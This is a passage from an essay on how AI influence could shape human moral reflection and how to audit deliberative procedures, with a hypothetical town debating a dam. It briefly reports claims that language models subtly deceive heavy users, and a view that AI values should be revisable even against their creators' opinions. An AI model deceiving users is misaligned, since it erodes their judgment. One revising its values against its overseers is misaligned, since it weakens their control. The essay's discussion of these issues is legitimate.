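But an influence can also change the standards people use to judge it, as the egoist novel does. Davidad and Alfour disagree about how well people can guard against this. Davidad advises people who talk to language models a lot to insist on honesty and learn to spot subtler deceptions, so that the models influence them in ways they endorse. Alfour considers this advice harmful. He thinks that if someone keeps objecting to deceptions until she no longer notices any, she has more likely reached the limit of what she can detect than put an end to them. Davidad answers that he still notices subtle deceptions every day and never claimed that they would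 stop.

Auditors could ask people the influence hasn't reached. In the *Dialogue*, davidad says some people should stay uninfluenced by language models so that humanity has a more legitimate way to approve a concept of good. But people can reject something because they haven't yet understood it. In 1970, someone who had never discussed sexual harassment might have seen no need for the term.

So auditors would have to report the answers of both the novel's readers and people who hadn't read it. If 85 per cent of readers endorsed its influence and only 20 per cent of the others did, the readers' approval would be weak evidence that the influence was benign, but the gap wouldn't show which group was right.

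### Better procedures without a perfect one

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can tell that one society is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just society is. Similarly, you can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. For deliberation, this means comparing the available procedures instead of searching for an undistorted result. For example, the town already knows that shuffling the binder is better than filing it alphabetically. The auditors would report each known fault, how large its effect is and what it would take to remove it.

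Alfour has another reason to prefer small steps. He thinks people can reason usefully about worlds that differ from the real one in one or two respects, which he calls "knobs". In his view, their conclusions about larger changes mostly reflect their own psychology. If he is right, a judgment about shuffling the binder deserves more trust than a theory of ideal deliberation.

However, procedures can be better in some ways and worse in others. Suppose the town ranks three of them on three criteria:

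| | Represents the town | Checks facts | Finds new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random panel | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Expert hearing | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Online forum | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

If the town always switches to a procedure that does better on two of the three criteria, it will replace the hearing with the panel, the panel with the forum, and the forum with the hearing. It could repeat this cycle forever, with each switch looking like an improvement. It could break the cycle by giving the criteria different weights, but would then have to justify the weights. Sen accepts that some options can't be ranked, so auditors who followed him would sometimes have to report that neither procedure is better.

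Removing known faults one at a time can also make the result worse if two of them had been cancelling each other out. Estlund raised this objection to copying the ideal as closely as possible. And people can't remove faults that they lack the concepts to notice.

### Keeping the question open

A society could also stop asking whether its conclusions came from a good process, and require only that people can challenge and reverse them. A distorted conclusion does less damage if somebody can still find the mistake and correct it. Leibo and colleagues propose something similar for AI. They want systems to keep adapting to feedback, and many overlapping authorities to share control over them. Davidad says in his conversation with Vals that AI systems should be given values only along with a way to revise those values, even against their creators' opinions.

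Auditors could report what it would take to reverse each decision. Suppose a panel approves the dam by 53 to 47 because of the order of the material in its binder, and the town's rules require a two-thirds vote to cancel a project. With the order reversed, a new panel would vote against the dam by 56 to 44, which isn't enough to cancel it. The dam would go ahead because of which order was used first. If a simple majority were enough, the second panel could cancel the dam, but the outcome would still depend on the order of the material in its binder. Auditors can report this without knowing which vote was closer to the truth.

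They would also have to check whether anyone is likely to use the right to object. If everyone held one of the beliefs that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear people could never give up, the rules could allow a challenge that nobody would make.

The most serious objection is that this standard can't approve an irreversible choice, the kind of choice a long reflection is supposed to prepare for. Gloor makes the related point that individuals have to become less open-minded toward the end of their reflection to reach a conclusion. Waiting can also do harm. If a great flood comes about once every fifty years, a town that leaves the question of the dam open for a century should expect about two floods in that time.
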